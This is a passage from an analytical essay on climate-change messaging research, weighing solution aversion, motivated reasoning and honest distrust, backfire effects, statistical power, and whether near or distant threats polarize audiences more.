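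The researchers wrote that the message about regulation had backfired among strong supporters of free markets. But the experiment had no control group, so the market video may have raised their estimates and the regulation video may have had no effect.

Readers may also dislike a remedy because of what it would cost them. Henriks, in *Left and right's climate support affected differently by cost increase*, discusses research in which higher personal costs lowered worry about climate change among people on the right. The trucking firm's owner dislikes a fuel tax partly because she thinks it unjust and partly because she would have to pay it. Campbell and Kay emphasized conflicts between a remedy and people's principles. If personal costs also reduce worry, even a remedy that suits her principles might make her doubt the threat if she has to pay for it.

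More recent experiments, reported in *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025), started with issues that had no strong political associations. The researchers attached liberal or conservative remedies to them and asked people how important or concerning they found the issues. In four experiments, Democrats and Republicans became divided over issues that had not divided them before. Kafka and colleagues attribute this partly to solution aversion and partly to what they call solution attraction, exaggerating a problem because its remedy suits one's politics.

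Solution attraction makes a gap between groups harder to interpret. For example, liberals and conservatives might both rate their concern about an unfamiliar problem at 40 out of 100 before reading a message that recommends a new federal agency. If liberals then rise to 50 and conservatives stay at 40, the gap comes entirely from attraction. If liberals stay at 40 and conservatives fall to 30, the gap is the same size, but the message has backfired among conservatives. Because Kafka and colleagues found evidence of both attraction and aversion, a communicator who chooses a partisan remedy may raise concern on one side and lower it on the other.

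The results also mean that people can divide over a danger before beliefs about it become a sign of group membership. Kahan's theory predicts resistance when accepting a belief would lower people's standing in their group, and that link between belief and standing takes time to develop. A disliked remedy can apparently affect readers the first time they encounter the problem. Solution aversion is therefore the more likely of the two mechanisms for a new danger such as AI, provided that people associate the danger with a remedy they dislike.

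These later experiments extended the idea to new topics, so they do not provide a second estimate of the difference between 22 and 55 percent. Campbell and Kay also worked on the 2025 paper, so the covid experiment is the more independent check on their theory, although its results were mixed.

### Explanations that are easy to confuse with it

Many people accept a threat but oppose a remedy for it. The owner of the trucking firm might believe everything in the article and still think a fuel tax would ruin small businesses without doing much for the climate. In national surveys in 2014 and 2016, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that most Republicans believed in climate change, although less strongly than Democrats. Doubt about climate change therefore can't be the only reason people oppose climate policy.

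For this reason, a study that measures only support for policies can't detect solution aversion. Researchers need to ask about the danger separately, as Campbell and Kay did. Across 76 American experiments with a control group, attempts to change people's minds about climate change raised support for policies less than they raised belief in the problem.

Party loyalty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is "about ideology not about party membership", by which he meant a person's own convictions and not loyalty to a group. Two of the experiments give him some support. The crime experiment divided people by their views on gun control, and in the covid experiment, attitudes to free markets made a difference when the researchers analysed them separately from general political ideology.

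Remedies are often associated with a political party. Americans have heard Democrats argue for regulation and Republicans for free markets, so a remedy can work as an elite cue, a signal from prominent figures about what people on their side think. A Republican who reads a climate warning that proposes a carbon tax may conclude that the warning comes from the other side and discount it for that reason. Van Boven and colleagues found that both ordinary citizens and politicians favoured climate policies from their own party, so support can depend on a policy's sponsor as well as its content. This does not establish that the sponsor also changes belief in the threat.

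Party rivalry plays a larger role in the 2025 experiments than Campbell's remark in 2014 suggested. Kafka and colleagues found that zero-sum beliefs, in which one party can gain only at the other's expense, help to explain why partisan remedies divide people over neutral issues. Someone who thinks this way may resist acknowledging a problem because doing so would help the other party win. A clearer test would attribute the same remedy to Democrats for some readers and to Republicans for others, vary the remedy as well, and ask everyone how serious the problem is. If personal conviction explains the doubt, only changing the remedy should affect the answers.

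People may also deny a danger because thinking about it frightens them. Campbell contrasted this with solution aversion when he told Duke Today, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." Fear of warming can't easily explain why Republicans' estimates depended on the remedy, since everyone read about the same 3.2 degrees. A defender of the fear explanation could reply that a remedy people trust makes a frightening problem easier to face, while an unwelcome one leaves their fear unchanged. A control group that read about the warming with no remedy would help distinguish the two explanations, because only solution aversion predicts that an unwelcome remedy will make people more doubtful than no remedy at all.

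Readers may also take an unwelcome remedy as a clue to the motives of the person giving the warning, and reasonably trust that person less.

### What nearness should do to the aversion

Solution aversion gives critics of proximity messages one of their better arguments. The trucking firm's owner can leave the fuel tax to a later government if seas will rise by the end of the century. But if her town will flood within five years, somebody has to act soon, and she may be paying the tax next spring. The nearer threat should therefore make her more averse to the tax and give her a stronger motive to doubt that the flood is coming.

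A nearer threat may make the remedy more unwelcome, but it also makes being wrong about the threat more harmful, as it does for someone protecting her standing in a group. The prediction that messages about near threats backfire holds only if, as the threat gets nearer, people's dislike of the remedy grows faster than their alarm.

People may also think of different remedies as the threat comes closer. A warning about the planet brings to mind carbon taxes and international treaties, while a warning about flooding on one street may bring to mind sandbags, insurance or a better drain. Conservatives have little reason to dislike these local measures on principle. Research on the political divide over climate change has mostly been about reducing emissions, and its results may not apply to measures that protect people from the effects.

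None of the experiments described above varied both the nearness of the threat and the remedy. The threat in the covid experiment was very near, with deaths projected within months in the participants' own country, but there was no distant version for comparison. The experiment does suggest that solution aversion can still occur when a threat is near.

Testing the prediction would require at least four messages and a control group. The table below gives invented results for people who dislike regulation and whose concern averages 40 out of 100 without a message.

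| | Remedy is new regulation | Remedy is private technology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant threat | 42 | 46 | 4 |
| Near threat | 38 | 50 | 12 |

As predicted, the difference between the remedies grows from 4 points to 12 when the threat is near. The near message about regulation backfires by 2 points, but the near message about private technology raises concern more than any other message. A communicator with these results would have good reason to change the remedy but no reason to make the threat more distant.

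Aversion could also grow with nearness without causing a backfire. If the near scores were 46 and 58, they would also differ by 12 points, but both would be above the control group's 40. That result would support the critics' second premise but not their third.

In Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About*, Kafka and Campbell suggest presenting a problem with several remedies, so that people don't associate it only with the remedy one side prefers. A message about a nearby threat could do the same, for example by mentioning private flood insurance alongside public flood defences. Experimenters who leave the remedy out of such a message should at least ask participants which remedy came to mind, because people who read about the local threat may have pictured sandbags while those who read about the distant one pictured a tax.

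## Motivated rejection or reasonable distrust

Identity-protective cognition and solution aversion both assume that people have a motive for doubting a danger. But a person can also doubt a warning because she wants the truth and doesn't trust the source. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, pointed out that people who doubt for either reason often respond in the same way, so much of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change fits ordinary distrust equally well. Researchers call explanations observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations.

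### One warning, three honest readers

Suppose a campaign group tells the residents of a town that climate change will make their river flood within ten years, and calls for a higher fuel tax. Amira, Ben and Carla each initially see a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the threat is real. All three want an accurate answer and apply Bayes' rule correctly. They differ only in how they think the group decides what to say.

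Amira thinks the group would issue this warning with probability 0.9 if the threat were real and 0.3 if it were not. Ben thinks the group warns about floods whatever the evidence shows, so he puts the probability at 0.9 either way.

Carla also considers the remedy the group proposes. If the river were going to flood, she would expect the group to ask for a flood wall, so she puts the probability of a warning that asks for a fuel tax at only 0.5. If the river were safe, she thinks the group would probably use a flood scare to promote the tax anyway, so she puts the probability at 0.8.

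| | Probability of this warning if the threat is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| Carla | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 13.5% |

The message has backfired with Carla, because she is now less convinced than she would be if she had read nothing. She may be wrong about the group, but her only motive was accuracy.

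Dan also starts at 20 percent and ends at 13.5. If he weighed the group's record fairly, he would agree with Amira, but his friends would think less of him for taking the warning seriously, so he finds reasons to treat it as Carla does. A researcher who measures only what people believe before and after the message can't tell Dan from Carla. Asking them to explain themselves may not help, because Dan will say he distrusts the group and may sincerely think so. Kunda argued that people need respectable reasons for the conclusions they want, and distrust of a campaign group gives Dan one.

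The same ambiguity appears in real surveys. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) describes a survey in which 72 percent of strong Republicans recognized that scientists think humans are causing climate change, but only 36 percent thought so themselves. Some of those who recognized the consensus but didn't share it may have been protecting their standing as Republicans, while others may have believed that climate scientists exaggerate and distrusted the consensus for that reason.

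The distinction is also harder to draw when we consider how Carla came to distrust the campaign group. If the group has misled the town before, her distrust is plainly reasonable. If she picked it up from politicians she likes, it may have started as party loyalty, even though she now applies it honestly.

### Why common experiments can't separate them

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experimental designs often fail to isolate political motives. In one, which they call Outcome Switching, everyone reads about the same research methods, but the experimenters tell some people that the research reached a conclusion their side likes and tell others that it reached the opposite conclusion.

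Kahan used this design in a 2013 experiment on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that measures whether people stop to think analytically. After taking the test, some American participants read that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on it, and others read that sceptics do. Participants on the left tended to rate the test as more valid when told that people who accept climate change did better, and participants on the right when told that sceptics did.

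The experiment can't show whether people's ratings came from defending their side, as it appears, or from what they already believed. Switching the result changed both whether it flattered their side and whether it fitted their beliefs. Someone on the left, for example, may have spent years hearing careful arguments from people who accept climate change and careless ones from people who don't. A test that ranks the sceptics higher conflicts with her experience, so she has an honest reason to doubt it. Kahan's gun-ban experiment has the same weakness.

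In the other design, Party Cues, experimenters attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. Druckman and two colleagues did this in 2013 with arguments for and against drilling for oil. Bayes and colleagues report that Republicans thought an argument was weak when it came from Democrats and stronger when it came from Republicans. Democrats also favoured their own side. But a party label is also information. A voter who thinks the other party leaves out inconvenient facts has reason to discount its arguments, as Ben discounted the flood warning.

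Both designs violate the excludability assumption, which requires that random assignment affect people's answers only through what the experimenters want to study, here political motivation. In these designs, the assignment also changes how believable the information is.

### Experiments that fix the source or change the motive

One way to rule out distrust is to tell people exactly how reliable the source is. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, did this with 501 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, from 0 to 100. Half the statements would favour Democrats if true and half would favour Republicans, and half of each set were true. After each rating, the screen showed TRUE or FALSE, and participants knew that this signal was right two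 times out of three. After finishing all 16, they rated every statement again.

A signal that is right two times out of three has a likelihood ratio of 2, so Bayes' rule determines exactly how far each person should move. One of the statements was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. If a Democrat gave this a 40 percent chance and then saw TRUE, her odds should have doubled from 2:3 to 4:3, or 57 percent. Suppose she moved only to 45 percent, but moved to 57 percent when she saw TRUE for a statement that suited Democrats and that she had also given a 40 percent chance. Distrust of the source could not justify the difference, because the source was equally reliable both times.

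The researchers mainly wanted to know whether analytic thinkers are more politically biased. In this study and a second one, they found little evidence of that, and people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up consistently closer to the answers Bayes' rule gives. These results agree with the replications that found no effect of numeracy on political bias, but they don't mean that nobody was biased.

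The design is also very different from real life. Flood warnings don't come with a known accuracy rate, and most of the reader's task is judging how far to trust them. Participants also had to remember the signals until the second round, which could make them revise their beliefs too little for reasons unrelated to politics.

A related approach is to measure people's trust in the source instead of their belief in the claim. An experimenter could ask Carla for an estimate of the river's future height that she considers equally likely to be too high or too low. A source of unknown reliability then tells her that the true figure is higher. Because she considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, the message gives her no evidence about whether the source is reliable. If people trust such a source more when it gives the answer their party would like, the most plausible explanation is that they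 want that answer.

Experimenters can also try to change what people want. Asking Carla to be accurate should make no difference, since she is already trying to be, but it might make Dan respond more like Amira. Bayes and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment on an American energy law in which people supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. They also spent longer on the information when the other party had endorsed the law, which suggests that they were looking for faults. Party endorsements had less influence on participants whom the experimenters had asked to form an accurate opinion. This is hard to explain if everyone already wanted to be accurate, although the request may also have made people read more carefully.

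In 2020 Bayes, Druckman and two colleagues took this approach to climate change, inducing different motives in Republicans who were reading about it. Bayes and colleagues' 2026 review, which contains no new experiment, cites that work as evidence that people's views on the climate are shaped both by wanting to fit in with a group and by wanting to be right. An experiment like this can show that a motive changes people's responses, but not how many people have that motive when they read the news at home.

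The setting may give people a motive to reject information. *What Motivates Reasoning?* (Groenendyk and Krupnikov, 2021) reports three experiments in which labelling information as "political" made people want to argue against it and polarized their opinions. It reports no such urge without the label. If the same people resist or accept information depending on a label, resistance is not a fixed trait of Republicans or Democrats. But someone who learns that a message is political may also reasonably expect it to be one-sided, so these experiments don't completely rule out distrust as an explanation.

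In their 2026 review, Bayes and colleagues asked whether extreme weather pushes people towards accuracy, because mistakes about the climate then have more immediate consequences. They found little evidence that it does, and equally little that it generally makes partisan reasoning worse. They want researchers to test directly which motives a situation evokes before attributing anyone's opinion to motivated reasoning.

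### How often messages reverse opinion

The objection to proximity messages holds only if people's resistance, whatever its cause, is strong enough to reverse the messages' effect. The idea that this happens regularly owes a lot to Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave people mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, and added a correction for some readers. In two of their studies, the correction strengthened the false belief among people already inclined to hold it, a result they called the backfire effect.

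The best-known case concerned the Bush administration's claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Nyhan's *Corrections research in Washington Post* quotes a newspaper's summary of the results. Among conservatives who read only the administration's claims, 34 percent thought Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the American invasion. Among those who also read a refutation, based on an official report that Iraq had no such weapons, 64 percent thought Iraq had them.

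Readers who wanted only the truth could have produced some of that increase. Imagine a conservative who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq had weapons an inspection would find, a 25 percent chance that it hid or destroyed them in time, and a 25 percent chance that it had none. He reads the refutation and accepts that inspectors found nothing, but isn't convinced that Iraq had no weapons. This rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two at 50 percent each. His belief that Iraq hid or destroyed its weapons has doubled, so his answer to a survey question about hidden weapons would count as a backfire, even though his belief that Iraq had weapons at all has fallen from 75 percent to 50.

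In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) later looked for the effect on a much larger scale. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, testing corrections on 52 issues, and found no backfire even though they chose polarized subjects where it seemed most likely. An earlier version of the research, reported by Poynter (2016), covered 36 issues and 8,100 people. The only backfire there was on the Iraqi weapons, and it did not appear when Wood and Porter worded the correction more simply.

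*The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly moved liberals towards the facts on 85 percent of issues, moderates on 96 percent and conservatives on 83 percent. So people responded somewhat less when a correction was politically awkward for them, but on the remaining issues they did not move clearly in either direction.

Finding no backfires on 52 issues doesn't prove that they never happen. If corrections backfired on one issue in 20, a sample of 52 would still contain no backfire about 7 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the issues are a random sample and that each test would have detected a backfire. If either assumption is wrong, the true rate could be somewhat higher than the calculation suggests, but it can't plausibly be high enough to make backfire the normal response.

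Political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reached a similar conclusion using arguments and evidence as well as plain corrections. They ran three survey experiments, including one on gun control, and found no backfire even under theoretically favourable conditions. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) also concludes that earlier research as a whole doesn't justify describing partisan motivated reasoning as pervasive or inevitable. Nyhan himself reassessed the backfire effect in 2021 and accepted that it is rare. He argued instead that false beliefs persist because the effects of corrections fade while politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims.

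One of the exceptions is about climate change. Bayes and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Republicans read one of eight messages calling for more government action. The messages came from a Republican or a Democratic former member of Congress and appealed to economics, national security, morality or natural disasters. None of them raised support for government action, and three significantly lowered it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at the usual threshold for significance a message with no effect has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing harmful, and eight of them would produce 0.2 false backfires on average. But the experiment measured support for government action, not concern about the climate.

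Tone also seems to matter. *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment in which participants read counterarguments tailored to their beliefs. On issues people cared deeply about, mild counterarguments made them less certain, but vitriolic ones pushed them further towards the view they already held. This could be motivated reasoning, since an insult threatens people's self-respect. It could also be distrust, since insults give readers grounds to think the writer isn't weighing the evidence fairly.

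People who resist a message more often ignore it than turn against it. In a 2018 experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, Republicans who knew a lot about climate change were the only people unmoved by a message about the scientific consensus on it, but they didn't become more sceptical.

People who criticize a message may still be influenced by it, so criticism alone doesn't show that the message failed. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Kunda in which people read research linking heavy coffee drinking among women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticized the research more than other participants did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of getting the disease.

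Most of the large tests dealt with corrections of specific claims. Persuading people that a danger deserves their concern, as a proximity message is meant to do, is harder than persuading them that a particular statement is false. The rarity of backfire among corrections is a good reason to expect it to be uncommon among warnings too, but it is weaker evidence than a test of the warnings themselves would be.

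### When opposed groups move together

Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that when people with opposing views receive the same information, they usually move in the same direction by similar amounts. This pattern, called parallel updating, corresponds to the "parallel gain" row in the earlier table of invented results, where both groups gained five points.

Bayes' rule predicts something close to this when both groups have the same modest trust in the source. If the groups' scores were probabilities and everyone gave the message a likelihood ratio of 1.25, Group A would rise from 70 percent to 74.5 and Group B from 40 percent to 45.5. So a wide gap between two groups is not evidence that one of them is immune to persuasion, because they may have started far apart, or heard different things in the past, and be responding to new evidence in much the same way.

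The pattern also makes it easy to misjudge a campaign. If two parties both become more concerned over ten years of warnings but stay as far apart as before, an observer who sees only the gap may conclude that the warnings had no effect on one of them.

Parallel updating doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. Perhaps Group B would have gained ten points if its members had weighed the message fairly, but gained only five because of loyalty to their group. Parallel updating also doesn't rule out a backfire in a small minority of Group B, which wouldn't show in the group's average.

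This evidence weakens the third premise of the argument against proximity messages much more than the first. Some people clearly resist unwelcome threats, and the experiment with the accuracy request suggests that motives are part of the reason. But the first premise is that they resist because the threat endangers their standing or their values, and few experiments have ruled out honest distrust. A critic of proximity messages could accept this and base the argument on distrust instead, since Carla's belief fell without any influence from her group. The critic would then need to explain why a nearer threat would make people trust the messenger less.

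The third premise, that resistance outweighs the added concern, is doubtful as a general rule. People who resist a message usually change their views less than others do, or not at all. It is reasonable to start by assuming that an untested warning will raise concern a little in most groups, and anyone who expects it to backfire needs evidence about that kind of message and that audience.

### Another messenger or another remedy

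A communicator who meets resistance needs to know its cause, because different causes call for different responses. If people distrust the campaign group, a messenger they trust may persuade them. Suppose Carla heard the same forecast from a flood engineer with no stake in fuel taxes, and she thought he would give it with probability 0.9 if the threat were real and 0.3 if it were not. Her estimate of the probability that the threat is real would then rise from 20 to 43 percent, as Amira's did.

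A new messenger would do much less to persuade the owner of the trucking firm in the earlier example. She doubts the danger because she thinks fuel taxes are unjust, and she would still have that reason if the engineer gave the warning but proposed a fuel tax. She needs to hear about a remedy she could accept. Neither change may be enough for Dan, who is worried about what his friends will think. It might help him more to learn that some of them already take the danger seriously.

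A single change can work for several reasons, so it is easy to mistake one cause for another. Replacing the fuel tax with a flood wall would please the trucking firm's owner, but it would also reassure Carla, who took the tax as a sign that the group had an ulterior motive. Distrust could also explain Campbell and Kay's finding about regulation and the free market. A messenger from the reader's own party may seem more trustworthy, but he may also signal that party members can accept the threat without losing face.

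Communicators can learn more by changing one thing at a time. The 2016 experiment with eight messages varied the messenger but kept the call for government action the same, and even the messages from a Republican did not raise Republicans' support. This gives reason to doubt that a friendly messenger is enough when people object to the remedy.

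## Whether nearness makes politics matter more or less

Some people resist unwelcome warnings, but this is a reason to avoid messages about near threats only if people resist more when the threat is near. Researchers can test this by comparing how far apart political groups' views are after messages about near threats and after messages about distant ones.

Critics expect nearness to increase the conflict between a threat and a reader's group or values. If they are right, people who dislike regulation should look harder for faults in a warning about a near threat than in one about a distant threat, while people who already want stricter regulation should welcome it more. The two groups should therefore end up further apart after a near message than after a distant one.

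Construal level theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that people rely more on their values when a threat is distant. An American may see a flood in Indonesia as an example of climate change, about which he already has a political opinion. A flood on his own road makes him think about his basement and how to get the children to school. Chu and Yang (2020), in *Their Economy and Our Health*, cite an experiment in which ideology influenced people's opinions about immigration policy more when the social distance was greater.

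Hart and Nisbet made a similar prediction for a different reason. They argued that people who want to dismiss a climate warning look for reasons not to identify with the victims it describes, and distance is one such reason. A Republican in New York State can tell himself that French farmers have nothing to do with him, but he would find that harder to believe about farmers a few miles away.

The table shows what each theory might predict for the two invented groups used earlier. Without a message, concern averages 70 in Group A and 40 in Group B.

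| | After a distant message | After a near message |
|---|---|---|
| If nearness sharpens the conflict | A 74, B 42 (gap 32) | A 78, B 37 (gap 41) |
| If distance makes people rely on politics | A 78, B 37 (gap 41) | A 74, B 42 (gap 32) |

Each row includes a backfire, because Group B falls from 40 to 37 in one of the cells, but neither theory needs one.

### Farmers in New York, Georgia and France

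Hart and Nisbet's experiment is often cited as proof that climate messages backfire. They recruited 240 adults in shopping malls in a rural part of upstate New York and gave each a $5 gift card. A third read nothing, while the rest read a simulated news story about how climate change could make diseases such as West Nile virus more likely to infect people who work outdoors. The story named and pictured eight farmers who might be at risk.

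Everyone who read a story saw the same photographs, but Hart and Nisbet changed the headline, the text and the farmers' names. The farmers lived in upstate New York in one version and in either Georgia or France in the other. Neither version mentioned a political party.

Participants then rated three statements from 1 to 7. Two called for immediate increases in regulation and taxes on industries that emit a lot of greenhouse gas. The third said that concern about climate change was unwarranted and no action was needed, and Hart and Nisbet scored it in reverse. Totals could range from 3 to 21 and averaged 16.4.

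The story about distant victims widened the gap between the parties. It raised support among Democrats and made Republicans less supportive than Republicans who had read nothing, which is a backfire in the full sense.

The local story also raised Democrats' support, but the paper is inconsistent about its effect on Republicans. According to the results section, reading a story significantly reduced Republicans' support, with no distinction between the two versions. According to the discussion, only the distant story reduced their support, and Republicans who read the local story were "unmoved". The difference between the parties' responses to the local story is also reported inconsistently, as marginal in the text, with a p-value of up to 0.10, and as significant at the 0.05 level in the table of results.

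In Hart and Nisbet's experiment, the evidence of polarization is stronger for the distant story than for the local one. The coefficient for how a story's effect varied with readers' Republican leaning was −0.34 for the distant story and −0.19 for the local story. But Hart and Nisbet did not report a direct test of whether these coefficients differ, so the experiment doesn't establish that the distant story divided people more over policy.

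They did compare the two stories directly on how much readers identified with the farmers, using a scale from 4 to 28. Their model implies that a strong Republican scored about 5.5 points lower for distant farmers than for local ones, and a strong Democrat about 5 points higher, although they describe Democrats as identifying equally with both. People who identified more with the farmers were also more supportive of the policies. These results fit the idea that distance gives Republicans a reason to withhold sympathy. They are weaker evidence that sympathy changed views on policy, since people who already liked the policies may have been readier to identify with the victims.

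The backfire was mainly lower support among Republicans for regulation and taxes, so it doesn't show whether they had come to doubt the threat or only to dislike the remedies more.

Hart and Nisbet advised communicators to focus on local effects, and to include local implications when writing about distant victims, to lower the risk of a boomerang effect among conservatives. Their experiment supports the claim that a climate message can backfire, but their conclusion about nearness was the opposite of the critics'.

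### How many people such an experiment needs

The number of participants matters a great deal here, because party differences are so hard to measure. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that really exists, which they call 80 percent power. For that, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically pushes an estimate from the truth. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to pass it four times out of five.)

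If N people are split equally between a message and a control group, the standard error of the average effect is 2/√N standard deviations. The number of people needed is therefore:

N = (2 × 2.8 ÷ effect)²

For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, this gives 56², or about 3,100 people. A difference of that size between two equally large parties takes four times as many, or about 12,500.

| People compared | Smallest average effect with 80% power | Smallest party difference with 80% power |
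|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 850 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 3,100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 8,500 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 12,500 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Hart and Nisbet had about 80 people in each condition, so each comparison of a story with the control group involved about 160. With that many people, they could reliably detect a difference between the parties in a story's effect only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations. A story would produce a difference that large if it raised Democrats' support by almost 2 points on their scale and lowered Republicans' support by the same amount. Adjusting for age, education and beliefs made their estimates more precise and may have reduced the smallest detectable difference to about 0.7, which is still very large for one short news story.

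When the true difference is modest, a small experiment that finds a significant difference will overestimate it. Suppose the true party difference was 0.2. An experiment with 160 people would find a significant result only about one time in ten, and its estimate would have to be at least 0.62, more than three times the true figure, to reach significance. So Hart and Nisbet's result is better evidence that the distant story divided people than of how much it divided them.

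The small sample also makes the local result less reassuring. If about a third of the participants were Republicans, only about 27 of them read the local story. The study could easily have missed a modest fall in their support, so describing them as "unmoved" doesn't show that local stories don't backfire.

### Ticks, coffee and imaginary floods

Haoran Chu and Janet Yang tested the effect of distance on larger samples. In *Taking climate change here and now* (2018), they surveyed 1,086 adults. Some read about climate change affecting something close and familiar, and others read about it affecting something distant and unfamiliar. Liberals and conservatives differed less in their perceptions of climate change when they read the near example, as construal level theory predicts. But people's cultural worldviews and environmental values influenced their support for policies and their willingness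 to act in much the same way whichever version they read. The near example was also more familiar, so familiarity could also explain the smaller gap in perceptions.

Their 2020 experiment tested whether the effect depends on the kind of harm. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 854 people who passed an attention check. Each person watched one of four animated videos lasting about a minute. Two were about climate change spreading babesiosis, a tick-borne disease that can kill, with one set in the United States and one in Indonesia. The other two were about damage to the coffee industry in the same two countries.

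According to the abstract, distance increased ideological polarization in both risk perception and support for climate policy, but the detailed results support this only for policy, and only in the disease videos. In those videos, moving the harm to Indonesia widened the gap in policy support between the two ends of the seven-point ideology scale by almost 1 point on a scale from 1 to 7. In the coffee videos, moving the harm made almost no difference to how strongly ideology predicted risk perception or policy support. For risk perception, the paper reports no significant interaction between ideology and distance, either alone or combined with the type of harm.

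This counts against the idea that distance always makes people rely on ideology. If it did, the video about coffee farmers in Indonesia should have divided Americans too. Chu and Yang suggest that conservatives are more receptive to messages about economic harms because they care more about the economy. The coffee videos also differed in more than location, since Americans mostly buy coffee while Indonesians grow a lot of it.

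Chu and Yang wrote that messages about distant health effects may backfire among people who are dismissive of climate change, but their experiment can't show a backfire because it had no control group that watched no video. Only 247 participants were conservative, about 62 per video, so the estimates for conservatives are also imprecise.

All of these experiments changed several kinds of distance together. For example, a farmer in France is further away than one in New York and is also a foreigner. Wang, Tan and Tsai (2025), in *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences*, tried to separate these kinds of distance with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a scenario independently. The paper is still a draft, so its estimates may change.

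In one study, researchers asked 700 American Republicans to imagine five floods, one after another. Each flood would strike either the participant's own county or a distant state, in one year or ten. It was extremely or slightly likely, and would kill about 100 people or only injure a handful. It would affect either areas with many Republican voters or areas with many Democratic voters. After each flood, participants answered questions about climate policy and their willingness to discuss it with other Republicans.

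Republicans' answers were 2 to 5 percentage points more favourable to climate action when the victims lived in Republican areas. Deadlier floods had a larger effect, of 3 to 10 points. Place, time and likelihood mostly made no significant difference. The exception was that floods in people's own county made them more willing to spend public money on flood defences, but not clearly more willing to spend it on cutting emissions. This fits the suggestion that a local flood makes people think of flood protection before they think of policies to cut emissions.

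Wang and colleagues found no sign that nearness made Republicans more resistant. Republicans' support for cutting emissions was not lower when the flood was in their own county or only a year away. But the study gave participants little opportunity to reject the threat. Before the first flood scenario, everyone read that the US Geological Survey had concluded that greenhouse gas emissions increase the risk of flooding, and the researchers then asked them to imagine that the flood was coming. Someone who accepts a flood for the sake of an exercise might still dismiss a real warning about one.

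The experiment also included no Democrats, so it can't show whether nearness widens or narrows the gap between the parties. The effect of the victims' party is ambiguous, because Republicans may have felt more sympathy for victims from their own party or less for victims from the other.

### Experiments in which nearness divided people more

Some results favour the critics, probably most clearly the Vermont experiment described earlier. The story about a local flood backfired with people who put more weight on their own success and enjoyment, while the story about Pakistan did not.

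That is the pattern the critics predict, but the groups differed in personal values, not in party. Identity-protective cognition explains this poorly, because people who want success and enjoyment don't form a community that would reject a member for worrying about floods. They may have disliked what acting would require of them, and a local flood may have made those demands seem more immediate. The result also concerned willingness to act, not belief in the threat.

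In a 2015 experiment by Roh and colleagues, a message that presented Lyme disease as a present danger caused by human activity made Republicans less inclined to accept the human cause and less willing to take part in conservation. The message combined nearness with a claim that many conservatives already rejected. A Republican would have nothing to object to in a warning that infected ticks are in the local woods this week, but might object if the warning also blamed people for their presence.

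This may help to reconcile the two theories. A near message could make people think about concrete details and so rely less on politics, unless one of those details is itself political. But Chu and Yang's videos were also about a tick-borne disease and climate change, and the distant version divided people more. Chu and Yang varied the country, while Roh and colleagues emphasized time, and no experiment described here compares the two directly.

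A near disaster doesn't stop people from responding along party lines. In an American experiment, participants read a politician's statement about the effects of wildfires and the need for action. For some of them, the statement also said that climate change had made the fires worse. Republicans who read that version thought the politician less capable of dealing with future wildfires and less sympathetic to the victims. The fires were equally near in both versions, so the difference came from the mention of climate change. Both measures were of how Republicans saw the politician, not of how they saw the danger.

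Living through a disaster may affect people differently from reading about one. *Disaster experience mitigates the partisan divide on climate change* (2024), a study of Texans, found a smaller gap between the parties among people who had experienced disasters. Scientific information linking extreme weather to climate change did not reduce the gap. The study therefore gives little support to the hope that a well-written local message can have the same effect as living through a flood, and no evidence that nearness itself makes people more partisan.

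### A trial in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial of 59,440 people mentioned earlier, which was large enough to measure small effects. The researchers randomly assigned participants in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. In the exercise meant to reduce psychological distance, participants read about recent natural disasters that climate change had caused in their own country, then wrote about the effects of climate change on their community.

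This exercise raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a credible range of 1.6 to 2.9. The standard deviation was about 24 points, so the effect was roughly 0.1 standard deviations. It was the largest of the 11 effects on belief, so most messages of this kind probably have effects too small for an experiment like Hart and Nisbet's to detect.

Vlasceanu and colleagues also looked at how the effect varied with people's starting beliefs, which they estimated because they hadn't asked about them in advance. The near exercise raised belief even among people who began below 35 on the scale, the group where critics would most expect a backfire, but it had little effect on their support for climate policy.

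The trial had no distant version of the exercise, so it can't show whether nearness divides people more or less than distance does. It is a better test of the critics' further claim that a near message will leave some groups less worried than no message.

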